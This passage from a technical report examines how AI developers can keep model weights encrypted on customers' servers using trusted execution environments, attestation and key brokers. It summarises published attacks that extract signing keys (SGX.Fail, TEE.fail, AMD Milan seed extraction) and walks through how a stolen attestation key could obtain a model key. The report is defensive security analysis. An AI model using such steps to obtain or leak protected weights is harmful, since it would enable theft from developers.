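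A developer with few customers can also encrypt the file separately for each one without using much storage. Twelve copies of a 140-gigabyte model take up about 1.7 terabytes. A leaked model key would then open only one customer's file. For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies with one key.

### Who runs the broker

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the broker:

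- **The cloud provider's key service.** This is the most convenient, and some of these services can already check attestations. But an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights without a TEE.
- **A machine the developer owns.** The cloud provider then has no access to the keys. The developer has to build a secure key service, validate the attestations correctly and protect a connection over an outside network.
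- **A TEE alongside the model.** The key never leaves protected memory. This is difficult to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage in which to keep a key.

They report that *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organization RAND, effectively requires the third option at its two highest security levels. Those levels are meant to stop thieves ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable states.

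NVIDIA's procedure puts the developer's keys in a key management system on the customer's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone other than the developer who controls such a system can technically decrypt the weights if only software enforces its policy. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* assigns the key policy to the model provider and the infrastructure to the customer. That division protects the developer only if the customer's administrators can't tamper with the key broker, so the broker needs its own protected hardware or an operator the developer trusts. NVIDIA appears to recognize the problem, since its *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats the architecture doesn't protect against.

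### Approved software can still leak

A matching measurement shows that the virtual machine started with the software the developer approved. If a flaw in that software lets a user run other code inside the virtual machine, that user can read the decrypted weights there, and the attestation will still be valid.

Old versions are a particular danger. Suppose the developer finds such a flaw in version 1 of its image and sends the bank version 2. If the policy still accepts version 1, a dishonest administrator can start the old image, pass every check, receive the model key and use the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" and advise developers to revoke a retired image's access to the key. The AACS authority similarly revoked old versions of WinDVD, but this protected only new discs. A key broker can refuse to give the old image the key, which protects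 even the weights already on the bank's disk, as long as nobody has extracted the key.

The bank also takes a risk, because the developer's sealed program will process its confidential records and NVIDIA's architecture does not protect against a malicious image from the model provider. The bank controls the network, so it can restrict where the virtual machine sends data. It can also ask for a reproducible build, in which both parties compile the same source code and compare the results byte for byte. NVIDIA thinks the parties can usually agree on signed and measured files without reading each other's code, but accepts that some customers will want a source review or an outside audit.

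NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through effects such as timing. Excluding physical attacks leaves out a lot when the machine is in the customer's own building. Outsiders can't fully check the remaining protections because most elements of NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing are closed, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* points out. Some are inside the chip, and NVIDIA distributes others only as compiled programs.

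### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE presented the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open format for the release policy. The manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence that a machine must present to receive the key. The developer and a custodian, who runs the key broker, sign it. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The broker needs a set of trusted manifests in advance, because otherwise a customer could write and sign a permissive policy and present it with the request.

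In Siddique's small demonstration, the broker released a placeholder key to a program that reported the approved measurement. It refused a second request because the reported measurement was not on the accepted list. The demonstration used invented evidence and involved no model weights or TEE.

OPAQUE also published 91 tests at four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10 tests), and its reference software passes them all. The tests cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, what happens while the model runs, and the records that connect a modified model to its original. They use synthetic certificates instead of the manufacturers' and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU's report. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* points out that a builder therefore has to test the hardware separately. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA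 H100 GPU, and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds.

According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE acknowledges published physical attacks on these chips and does not claim to have solved the problem. Someone who extracts a chip's key can produce valid signatures that a verifier cannot distinguish from the chip's own. All the designs in this section rely on signatures, so they share this weakness.

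Siddique drew too sharp a contrast in telling Help Net Security that existing confidential AI protects the customer from the model, while "WCM protects the model from the customer". By June, NVIDIA's architecture was already meant to protect the model from the customer, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic had listed deployment on customers' premises as a use a year before that. WCM adds a common policy format and a rule for renewing permission.

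| | Pattern Labs and Anthropic | NVIDIA | Weight Custody Manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Design principles | A reference architecture, with a tested version by Fortanix | A draft specification with software and tests |
| Who sets the release conditions | The model owner | The model provider | The developer and the custodian, who both sign |
| Where the broker runs | Three options | On the customer's premises, or as an online service from Fortanix | With the custodian |
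| Control after the key's release | Logging; keeping the broker offline between uses | Usually none until the next start | Regular renewal |

### Withdrawing permission, and working offline

If the bank stops paying, the developer can disable the model key. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the virtual machine should then fail to decrypt the model when it starts. But NVIDIA also says that attestation typically happens only once, at start-up. A virtual machine that is already running has the weights in memory, so the bank may be able to keep using the model until something forces a restart.

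WCM addresses this by requiring the virtual machine to renew its permission at set intervals. If a renewal fails, the machine must stop serving the model and erase the key. This requires a reliable clock, because if the bank can set the clock back, the program may never detect that its permission has expired. Siddique also warns that a change of status in the Python software does not prove that the key is gone from memory.

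The renewal interval is hard to choose for a customer with a poor connection. A ship that may be out of contact for a week needs an interval of at least a week, but its crew could then keep using the model for up to a week after the developer withdrew permission. With daily renewals, the developer would regain control sooner, but an honest crew would lose the model on the second day without a connection.

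A site with no outside connection can use NVIDIA's design if it has a broker on the premises and stored copies of the reference values that the verifier uses to check the GPU. The copies eventually expire. If they have expired, or if the broker has broken down, the next start fails.

Maintenance can also stop the model. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* allows the bank's staff to replace a failed virtual machine in an emergency. If their repair changes a measured component, the policy withholds the model key until somebody has reviewed and registered the new measurement. An urgent security patch may therefore have to wait for approval.

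None of these measures can recall weights that someone has already copied. Even a stolen copy of the encrypted file is worth keeping, because its key may leak later.

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is a 2025 proposal for AI chips that would enforce agreed rules on their own use, such as a rule that a set of weights decrypts only on named devices. If the developer encrypted the model key under the public keys of those chips, as in Naskar's Tessera design, the chips could decrypt it without a broker. The chips would then have true device keys again, and the developer would face the same problem as a disc maker, since every device a file was encrypted for could still decrypt it after delivery. FlexHEG is only a proposal, so it has no record of resisting owners who try to break it.

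### The cost in speed

Developers and customers will avoid this protection if it makes the model much slower. Most of the available measurements come from companies with an interest in confidential computing, including NVIDIA. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid (2026) of the company Confidential.ai, compares the same server with the protection on and off. The vendor Tinfoil (2026) and Yin and Wang (2026), of the company Phala, also tested Blackwell, a recent generation of NVIDIA GPUs.

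| Source | Task | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Serving a 397-billion-parameter model | 1.0 to 7.5 percent less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Serving, with well-configured software | About 1 to 3 percent less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Serving, with standard software | 30 to 40 percent less output |
| Yin and Wang | Serving | 13 to 27 percent less output |
| Tinfoil | Serving | From about 1 percent to over 100 percent more delay between tokens |
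| Asad and Grunseid | Training | 10 to 13 percent |
| Tinfoil | Training | 18 to 32 percent less output |

NVIDIA advertises performance of up to 98 percent of normal in its summary, which is fair for many of its results, but the worst is 92.5 percent. The larger performance losses that Phala and Tinfoil report deserve particular weight because both companies would benefit from smaller ones.

The results differ so much because the GPU calculates at nearly full speed and loses time mainly in communication. Asad and Grunseid found that each command from the processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. In a simulated model that sent 181 commands for each step, a step took 6.4 milliseconds with protection and 2.6 without. When they recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one batch, a step took 2.6 milliseconds with protection and 2.5 without. A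 bank may therefore lose a third of its capacity if it installs standard software without the kind of changes a specialist would make to avoid most of that loss.

The protection also slows model loading. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted link to one GPU, so a 140-gigabyte model would take at least 14 seconds to load. This hardly matters for a server that runs one model for weeks, but it does for one that keeps switching between models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) found that such a server had 45 to 70 percent higher throughput without the protection.

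Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes, and they did not test whether the protection works.

### Who uses these designs today

Model Vault Encrypted, a confidential computing product from the AI developer Cohere, uses the same kinds of processor and GPU protection mainly to keep customers' prompts and the model's answers private, rather than to protect the weights from the customer. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the customer's software checks the attestation before it sends any data, and encrypts each request so that only the TEE can read it. In the bank's deployment, by contrast, the developer checks a machine that the customer runs. Cohere's *Security Model* counts Cohere's own privileged staff among the possible attackers, and the system also has to keep out the cloud provider's staff.

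NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the reference architecture states that leading AI developers protect their models by serving them through cloud interfaces, which suggests that sending out encrypted weights is still the exception. The clearest public example from a frontier developer is SpaceXAI, which, along with Dell, uses confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights in Dell's on-premises systems, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. The same document names Deepgram, a smaller developer of voice models, which works with Fortanix in regulated industries. Both claims come from NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs describes how to build such a system but does not announce a product.

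These examples don't show how many customers have received encrypted weights. A developer may supply a bank or a ministry under a confidential contract and never announce it, so a company's silence is weak evidence that it hasn't sent weights to any customer.

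## Laboratory attacks on the hardware that holds the keys

A key broker relies on a signature when it releases a model key, and that signature is good evidence only if nobody has extracted the signing key from the chip. Researchers have tested whether this can be done by attacking their own machines. The attacks differed considerably in how much access and money they required, and in whether the stolen secret could be used on other machines.

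### Smart cards and a games console

Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn warned in *Tamper Resistance: A Cautionary Note* (1996) that people with modest budgets could extract keys from the smart cards and small processors then on sale. An attacker could open the chip and put fine needles on its wiring, or leave it closed and disturb its power supply so that the chip skipped an instruction.

Paul Kocher and two colleagues showed in *Differential Power Analysis* (1999) that an attacker can find a chip's secret key by measuring its electricity use, which varies slightly with the data the chip is processing. The attacker records this variation over many encryptions, guesses one byte of the key, and checks whether the guess predicts the variation. A byte has 256 possible values, so finding a 16-byte key one byte at a time takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with up to 2^128 when guessing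 the whole key at once.

A single calculation error can also reveal a key, as Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed in 1997. An RSA private key depends on two secret prime numbers whose product is public, and many cards compute a signature in two halves, one for each prime, before combining them. Suppose the primes are 5 and 11, so the product is 55, and the correct signature is 18. If an attacker disturbs the calculation for 11 and the card returns 13, the two signatures differ by 5, which is one of the secret primes. With real keys, the attacker uses a computer to find the largest number that divides both the difference and the public product, which it can do almost instantly.

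Microsoft designed the Xbox One, a games console released in 2013, on the assumption that its owners would physically attack the hardware. Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer, explained the design in a 2019 talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*. The designers did not trust anything outside the main chip, including the console's memory and hard disk. They wanted breaking one console to cost a player more than about ten games, or $600, and not to make the next one easier to break.

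The design held for more than 12 years. In March 2026, the researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated an attack on the original 2013 model. The attack, called Bliss, disturbs the main chip's voltage at two precise moments during start-up. It allowed Gaasedelen to run any program on the console and decrypt its games. Microsoft cannot patch the flaw, because the affected code is permanently written into the chip.

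Anyone repeating the attack still has to open a console and wire it up, so the designers largely achieved their second aim. Decrypted games can still spread, but Microsoft had replaced the Xbox One in 2020 and had less to lose by then.

### Two products that relied on SGX

Intel's SGX, which protects ultra-HD disc keys on personal computers, runs sensitive code in protected areas called enclaves. In *SGX.Fail*, Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues surveyed the known attacks on SGX and then used two of them against commercial products. Those two attacks required only control of the computer's software, which any owner has.

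One target was Secret, a blockchain network that runs financial contracts on encrypted data. The enclaves on all its computers held the same 32-byte seed and computed their decryption keys from it. A computer that joined the network received the seed after passing attestation. Joining did not require the deposit of about $35,000 needed to take a full part in running the network.

The researchers joined the network with a server whose Intel processor had a flaw that leaked fragments of an enclave's data. The flaw had been public since August 2022, but Intel's attestation service still rated the processor as trusted two months later. The researchers used the fragments to reconstruct the key that protected the seed on their own disk. They could then have decrypted every transaction in the network's history, although they tested this only on their own transactions.

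Secret's developers blocked new registrations, then excluded the affected processors and moved the network to a new seed. Like a new media key block on a Blu-ray disc, the new seed protects only later material, so anyone who copied the old seed can still read the old transactions.

The other target was PowerDVD, the only program licensed to play ultra-HD discs on personal computers. It comes without AACS device keys and downloads them from its maker, CyberLink, after an attestation. Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the attestation key from an unpatched processor, using an attack that had been public since 2018. They then ran PowerDVD's key-downloading code as an ordinary program and used the attestation key to sign a false statement that the code was running inside SGX. CyberLink's server sent them the device keys, which they used to play an unmodified disc on a Linux computer without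 SGX.

CyberLink's server accepted the statement even though the processor's status showed a known, unrepaired flaw. The company could have refused such computers, but many honest customers would then have been unable to play their discs. To restore the trusted status, customers had to update the motherboard's start-up software (the BIOS), usually by hand. The researchers measured how long six manufacturers took to publish updates after a flaw became public. The median ranged from 25 days for HP to 125 for Lenovo.

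An AI developer with a dozen corporate customers can insist on updates more easily than a company that sells disc software to the public. But insisting on updates would not have helped Secret, because Intel still rated the vulnerable processor as trusted. Intel had planned to withdraw that rating by March 2023, seven months after the flaw became public. It brought the date forward for some processors after the researchers reported their attack.

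*SGAxe* describes an earlier attack of this kind, which took an attestation key from Intel's own enclave and passed fake enclaves off as genuine.

### Learning a key from encrypted memory

The processors in most servers that offer confidential computing encrypt data before sending them to the memory modules. Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* (October 2025) that an attacker can learn secret keys from the encrypted traffic. They put an interposer, a small circuit board that exposes the electrical signals, between a memory module and its socket. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron.

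The attack works because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted block. An observer who sees block X, then Y, then X again cannot read any of them, but knows that the first and third contain the same data. A program that signs a message often looks up numbers in a small table, and the secret key determines which ones. The researchers could follow these lookups by recognizing repeated blocks, and work out the key from a single signature.

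Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, varied the encryption each time the processor wrote to memory, which prevented this. But it could protect only 512 megabytes, far too little for a 140-gigabyte model. Intel gave up the varying encryption so that the server version could protect a terabyte.

Chuang and colleagues experimented on Intel servers that had all available updates and passed attestation as fully trusted. They extracted from one server the key that certifies all its attestation keys, both for SGX and for TDX, Intel's protection for whole virtual machines. They could then use any computer to sign any statement they liked.

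They used this against several real systems. On BuilderNet, which assembles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, a dishonest operator could read other people's pending trades and profit by acting first. Against dstack, a tool from Phala for running programs in TDX, the researchers presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as if it were their own. Two applications, including a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

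The GPU's key remained secret and its report was genuine, but the forged processor report made the GPU appear to be in the researchers' computer. A verifier that accepts two separate reports therefore relies on the weaker chip to show that both chips are in the same machine.

Replacing the stolen attestation key would not be a complete repair. In another attack on Secret, Chuang and colleagues obtained the network's master key without using an attestation key. They did this by extracting the private key that one computer had used to receive the master key. The virtual machine's temporary private key has the same function in the designs for releasing model keys, so a similar attack on it would probably reveal the model key, though the researchers did not try this.

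Researchers recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 servers. AMD had recently added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the server's software, but not the signals on the memory wires. They did not report extracting AMD's attestation key, which a separate security processor handles.

### A root seed taken by software

Each AMD server processor has a random root seed in its fuses, tiny connections that the factory can permanently burn to store data. SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for virtual machines, derives the key that signs attestation reports from this seed and from the version of the security firmware. In simplified form, if R is the root seed and h is a hash function, the processor obtains the seed for version v by applying h to R 255 − v times:

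seed(v) = h^(255 − v)(R).

An attacker who takes over version 3 of the firmware and obtains its seed, which is R hashed 252 times, can hash it once more to get the seed for version 2. But the seed for version 4 is R hashed 251 times, so getting it would require reversing the hash function. Unless someone obtains R, a broker that accepts only version 4 or later is therefore safe even if the server's owner reinstalls version 3.

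In May 2026, Shen and Qin reported in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that they had extracted such seeds from EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Another team had extracted seeds in 2021 by disturbing the voltage, which usually requires opening the server, but Shen and Qin used only software. They assumed an attacker who controls the server's operating system and can replace its firmware, as an owner or administrator usually can.

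The attack starts with a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. Milan processors check AMD's signature on encrypted firmware but do not check the result after decrypting it, so someone who can interfere with the decryption key can make the processor run different code. The top-level key is the same in every Milan processor, so extracting it from one is enough to attack them all. AMD responded that year by raising the firmware's version number, so attackers were left with signing keys only for outdated versions.

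Shen and Qin then found a way around that repair. The processor stops software from reading the fuses that store R but still lets it burn more of them. Shen and Qin found two ways to recover R by burning fuses, which let them sign reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released.

AMD's reply was inadequate. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) covers only the first half of the attack and describes it as a legacy problem that modern firmware prevents. Shen and Qin quote AMD's answer to the second half, in which an internal expert saw no need for action because the attack depends on the earlier flaw. But nothing in a Milan processor stops the owner from reinstalling the old firmware, and AMD introduced keys that depend on the firmware version precisely to make doing so useless. The attack also falls within the threat model, because SEV-SNP is meant to protect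 virtual machines from hostile software on the server.

The researchers published working code, so other owners of Milan servers can repeat the attack, though they must do so on each processor because each has its own root seed. Later generations also check the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first half of the attack. A developer can therefore refuse to send model keys to Milan servers, but customers who own those servers would need newer machines.

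| Target | Access needed | Special equipment | Secret obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret network, by van Schaik and colleagues | Control of one's own server's software | None | A seed shared by the whole network |
| PowerDVD, by van Schaik and colleagues | Control of one's own computer's software | None | One processor's attestation key, then AACS device keys |
| Intel servers, by Chuang and colleagues | Physical access and control of the software | Under $1,000 | One server's certification key |
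| AMD Milan, by Shen and Qin | Control of the software and firmware | None | One processor's root seed |

### What an impostor can do with one stolen key

In the bank deployment, an administrator could not trick the broker by relaying an honest server's report, because the report contained that server's temporary public key. A forger does not have this problem. Suppose someone has extracted the attestation key from a second-hand server and now wants the model key:

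1. On an ordinary computer, the impostor creates a temporary key pair and asks the broker for the model key. The broker's verifier replies with a fresh nonce.
2. The impostor writes a report that contains the nonce, the approved software measurement and the impostor's own public key, and signs it with the stolen key. A GPU elsewhere supplies a genuine report of its own.
3. The verifier finds valid certificates, the right nonce and the right measurement.
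4. The broker encrypts the model key under the impostor's public key.

The impostor also needs a copy of the encrypted weights and whatever account or password the broker requires. But if the broker accepts any genuine chip, the impostor can use a key from a server that does not belong to the bank and may never have held the model. CyberLink's key server failed this way.

A stolen attestation key is still much less dangerous than a system-wide secret. The key from one Intel server does not help anyone compute the key of another, so a developer that learns of the theft can reject that server and continue to serve the rest. None of these experiments obtained a manufacturer's root signing key, which could be used to certify servers that do not exist.

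The decryption key shared by all Milan processors comes closer to a system-wide secret. The owner of any Milan processor can use it to begin the attack that reveals that processor's own seed, which makes the attack a class break. Nobody can sign an attestation report with the key or compute the root seeds from it.

A stolen key can be rejected only if the theft is known, and the server it was taken from works normally afterwards. An older Intel attestation scheme made detection even harder because it could conceal which processor had signed, to protect the owner's privacy. When it did, a service could not tell whether a thousand requests came from a thousand computers or from one stolen key. Intel's newer certificates contain a number unique to the processor, so a broker can at least notice when the same processor appears to request keys from two cities.

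Companies that buy servers have to consider that someone may have extracted the key before the purchase. After TEE.fail, a user named Elod asked on Intel's support forum whether an audit and a locked enclosure could rule this out. A lock alone cannot, because a thief needs access to the server only once and could have had it before the lock was installed.

### Outside the threat model

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the attacks on memory work. Responding to two earlier interposer attacks, Intel wrote that its server memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, as it had explained in 2021. It did not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel kept to this position in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the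 company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

This is a reasonable position for servers in a large cloud provider's data centre, where guards control access to the building and the provider would lose business if its staff attacked customers. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE separates who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. But the separation from the operator is only partial if the chip maker relies on the operator to keep people away from the memory sockets.

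Chuang and colleagues object that many projects use TEEs to avoid having to trust the operator. Secret, for example, let strangers join from anywhere if their attestation passed. A developer that sends model weights to a bank's own servers is in a similar position if it wants to protect them from the bank. The manufacturers have given fair warning, and companies that sell products built on these chips should repeat it to customers.

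Chip makers sometimes address attacks they call out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access. AMD released fixes for it in December 2025 as an extra precaution. Battering RAM, an interposer attack by researchers in Leuven and Birmingham, redirects memory addresses to read and change protected data. Intel recommends using an integrity mode on its recent processors to defend against it. Integrity checks detect changes, so they probably would not stop an interposer that only reads memory traffic, as in TEE.fail.

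Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption of its current processors with an update, so a full fix has to wait for new hardware. Until then, developers who want to resist physical attacks have to check who holds a server as well as what it is running.

### Approving particular machines

The simplest check is a list of approved processors. The broker refuses the request if the number in the processor's certificate is not on its list. A key stolen from a server elsewhere is then useless, even though its signatures are valid. The forger can write another processor's number in the report, but the signature will not match that processor's certificate.

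*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) compares several ways to decide which machines belong on the list. AMD can give a registered cloud provider a signing key that identifies the provider, but only cloud providers appear to be eligible. The organizations in the Proof of Cloud Alliance keep a shared register of processors and their locations. Adding a server requires evidence, such as a visit by members, and then a majority vote.

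Intel prefers to let owners vouch for their own machines. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a signed statement that a particular Intel server belongs to a named owner. The verifier checks that the server's identity in the statement matches the one in the attestation. The owner or another company acting for it may sign the statement, and the specification leaves the developer to decide whose signatures to accept.

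This draft provides no way to revoke an individual endorsement. Endorsements expire after five years by default in Intel's software, although Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to choose a shorter period. If a bank sold a server two years into a five-year endorsement, the buyer could present it as the bank's for another three years. The bank can prevent this by resetting the server before the sale, which gives the server a new identity that doesn't match the endorsement. The bank can also revoke the certificate used to sign the endorsement, but this cancels every other endorsement signed with it.

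TEE Anchor, which Sakurai presented in September 2026, is similar but works with processors from different manufacturers. An organization reads the unique number of each of its processors and signs a certificate for it. The verifier performs the normal attestation and then compares the numbers. The organization can publish its own list of revoked certificates without waiting for Intel or AMD. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. Sakurai also tested it with AMD's reports and, only in an emulator, with Arm's forthcoming server design.

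| Method | Who vouches for the server | Processors covered | How approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broker's own list | The developer or its broker | Any with a unique, certified number | The broker deletes the entry |
| Proof of Cloud | Members of the alliance | Those whose numbers its members can verify | A shared revocation list |
| Intel's endorsements | The owner, or a company acting for it | Intel | Expiry, or revocation of the signer's certificate |
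| TEE Anchor | The organization that manages the server | Intel, AMD and, in principle, Arm | The organization's revocation list |

Every method in the table assumes that nobody can tamper with an approved server. Sakurai states this assumption and excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's machines. To deal with keys stolen before delivery, Sakurai suggests resetting a server when it arrives, but leaves identifiers that change on a reset to future work. A key stolen from an earlier owner might therefore still match the new owner's certificate. Intel's endorsements handle this case better, because a reset changes the identity they use.

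Sakurai suggests that a financial institution, such as a bank, could issue certificates for its own servers. These would help the bank's clients confirm that their data are on its machines and not an impostor's. They would be much less useful to an AI developer that fears the bank might copy its model, because they would show that the server is in the bank's building, where bank staff could install an interposer.

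To guard against the bank as well, the developer would need someone other than the bank to vouch for the server and control access to it. The developer could place the server in an independent data centre, or in a locked enclosure at the bank that only the developer's staff may open. Either arrangement loses some of the convenience of running the model on the customer's own hardware.

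## Does the failure carry over to model weights?

The weights are the same for every customer, so one decrypted copy permanently ends the model's secrecy. But an AI developer may have ten customers, while a disc maker has ten million. The developer knows who its customers are, has contracts with them, releases keys online to machines that pass attestation, and can insist on guards.

### Who could use a stolen copy

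In their paper on the "darknet", their name for all the networks and methods people use to share copies, Biddle and colleagues explained why popular content leaks. They assumed that some users will always get a copyable version, that users will copy whatever interests them, and that fast connections link those users. By their argument, as Freedom to Tinker (2002) summarized it, copy protection has to be perfect because a single uncontrolled copy can supply everyone.

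For a leak to become a darknet, someone also has to carry, store and index the copies, and people need devices that can use them. A 20-megabyte model from a phone app meets these conditions as easily as a song does. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may not meet the last condition. According to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware), the weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone may download, take up about 1.56 terabytes and require at least eight NVIDIA GB300 GPUs. Most people who download such a model cannot run it.

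This protects a frontier developer less than it might seem, because the first stolen copy may do most of the harm. A government or criminal group with enough GPUs can make full use of a stolen model without sharing it, whereas a film pirate who shares nothing costs the studio one sale.

Biddle and colleagues thought goods sold to corporations faced less danger, because corporations mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks. That is reasonable for a corporation as a whole, but one employee is enough to cause a leak. RAND (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Meta had given LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked the other model. Both developers had chosen their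 recipients, but neither had locked the weights to particular hardware, so these cases are weak evidence about attested servers.

A contract gives the developer someone to sue. But Help Net Security points out that without such hardware, the developer has no technical way to enforce the contract once the weights leave its data centre.

### The arithmetic of many sites

Let p be the probability that a site leaks the decrypted weights while they are still worth stealing. If n sites leak independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is

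1 − (1 − p)^n.

Nobody has measured p for encrypted weights, so the values here are only examples:

| p for each site | 10 sites | 1,000 sites | 1,000,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 99.996% | Practically certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 63% | Practically certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | Practically certain |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |

To keep the total risk at 1 percent, a developer with ten sites must keep the risk at each site, p, to about 1 in 1,000. With a million sites, p must be about 1 in 100 million, and the record of televisions, disc players and phones gives no reason to think a consumer device can be that secure.

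The value of n should be the number of machines that could obtain the key, which may be larger than the number of customers. Since the TEE.fail attack, those machines include any genuine server whose attestation key a thief might extract, unless ownership endorsements or a list of approved processors limit n to the customers' own machines.

### A flaw shared by every chip

Sites that use the same chip do not fail independently. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone finds a serious flaw in the chip while the model is still valuable, and that each site then leaks with a probability of 20 percent. Otherwise p is 1 in 1,000, as before. For ten sites, the chance of at least one leak is

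0.1 × (1 − 0.8^10) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.999^10) ≈ 0.098.

With ten sites, the possible flaw raises the risk of a leak from 1.0 to 9.8 percent. With 1,000 sites, the risk rises only from 63 to 67 percent, and with a million, a leak is practically certain even without the flaw. A shared flaw therefore matters most to a developer with a few careful customers. Halving the number of sites to five would still leave a risk of 7.2 percent. A developer who estimates p from years in which nobody found such a flaw will be far too optimistic.

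Using different chips at different sites makes this worse. If five sites use one chip and five use another, and each chip has its own 10 percent chance of a flaw, the risk rises to 13.8 percent. A developer needs every chip to stay secure, whereas a hospital with two kinds of backup generator needs only one of them to work. The blogger elsiejang1 likewise argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that when AI companies spread their models over several makers' chips, the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre.

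### What separate keys change

Encrypting the model key separately for each machine helps with revocation and tracing, but the formula has no term for keys, and every machine still holds the same weights in memory.

Encrypting the whole file separately for each customer adds little security if the file is stored on ordinary disks, where any of the customer's administrators can copy it.

### File size and outgoing data

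RAND assumed that the size of frontier models makes their theft easier to monitor or prevent. A developer can exploit this by limiting how fast data may leave a site, whereas a studio cannot limit a disc owner's internet connection. A server that produces 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second sends out about 40 kilobytes of text a second. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second would leave room for that text, but a thief who used the whole limit would need 16 days to copy a 140-gigabyte model and six months to copy one the size of Kimi K3.

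The limit is much less useful at a customer's site. The customer controls the network and physical access, so a dishonest customer can carry the weights out on a disk. The encrypted weights are also already on the customer's disks, so the only secret left may be a 32-byte model key, which would take less than a thousandth of a second to send even at the limited rate. The size of the weights therefore protects them only from a thief who can read the decrypted model but cannot get the key or remove a disk.

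### What attackers can spend

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes and defines a security level for each. A site at level 3 should withstand attackers up to class 3.

| Class | Comparable team | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2. Professional opportunist | One capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 |
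| 3. Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| 4. Routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 people | A year | $10 million |
| 5. Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people | Years | $1 billion |

Insiders belong to class 3 because they already have access, although they have far less money than a syndicate.

The $105,000 that Chris Cary paid to have Sky's cards reverse-engineered falls between classes 2 and 3. Model weights could attract richer thieves. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so a rival could save a great deal by stealing such a model instead of training an equivalent one. States may want the weights regardless of their price.

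Cost is also a poor guide to what an attack requires. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, which an amateur could afford, but developing the attack took a team of specialists. RAND warns that a state's marginal cost is low because it has already built its tools and can reuse them.

As elsiejang1 explains, RAND's level 4 requires a trusted execution environment (TEE) that resists physical attacks. RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs did not offer this. A bank's server hall could not reach level 4 with these GPUs alone, so the developer would have to rely on people to guard the machines. The top level now has a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public research.

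### How long the secret is worth keeping

People still buy films that are decades old, but a frontier model soon has free competitors. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up the day a publicly available proprietary model had first reached each downloadable model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

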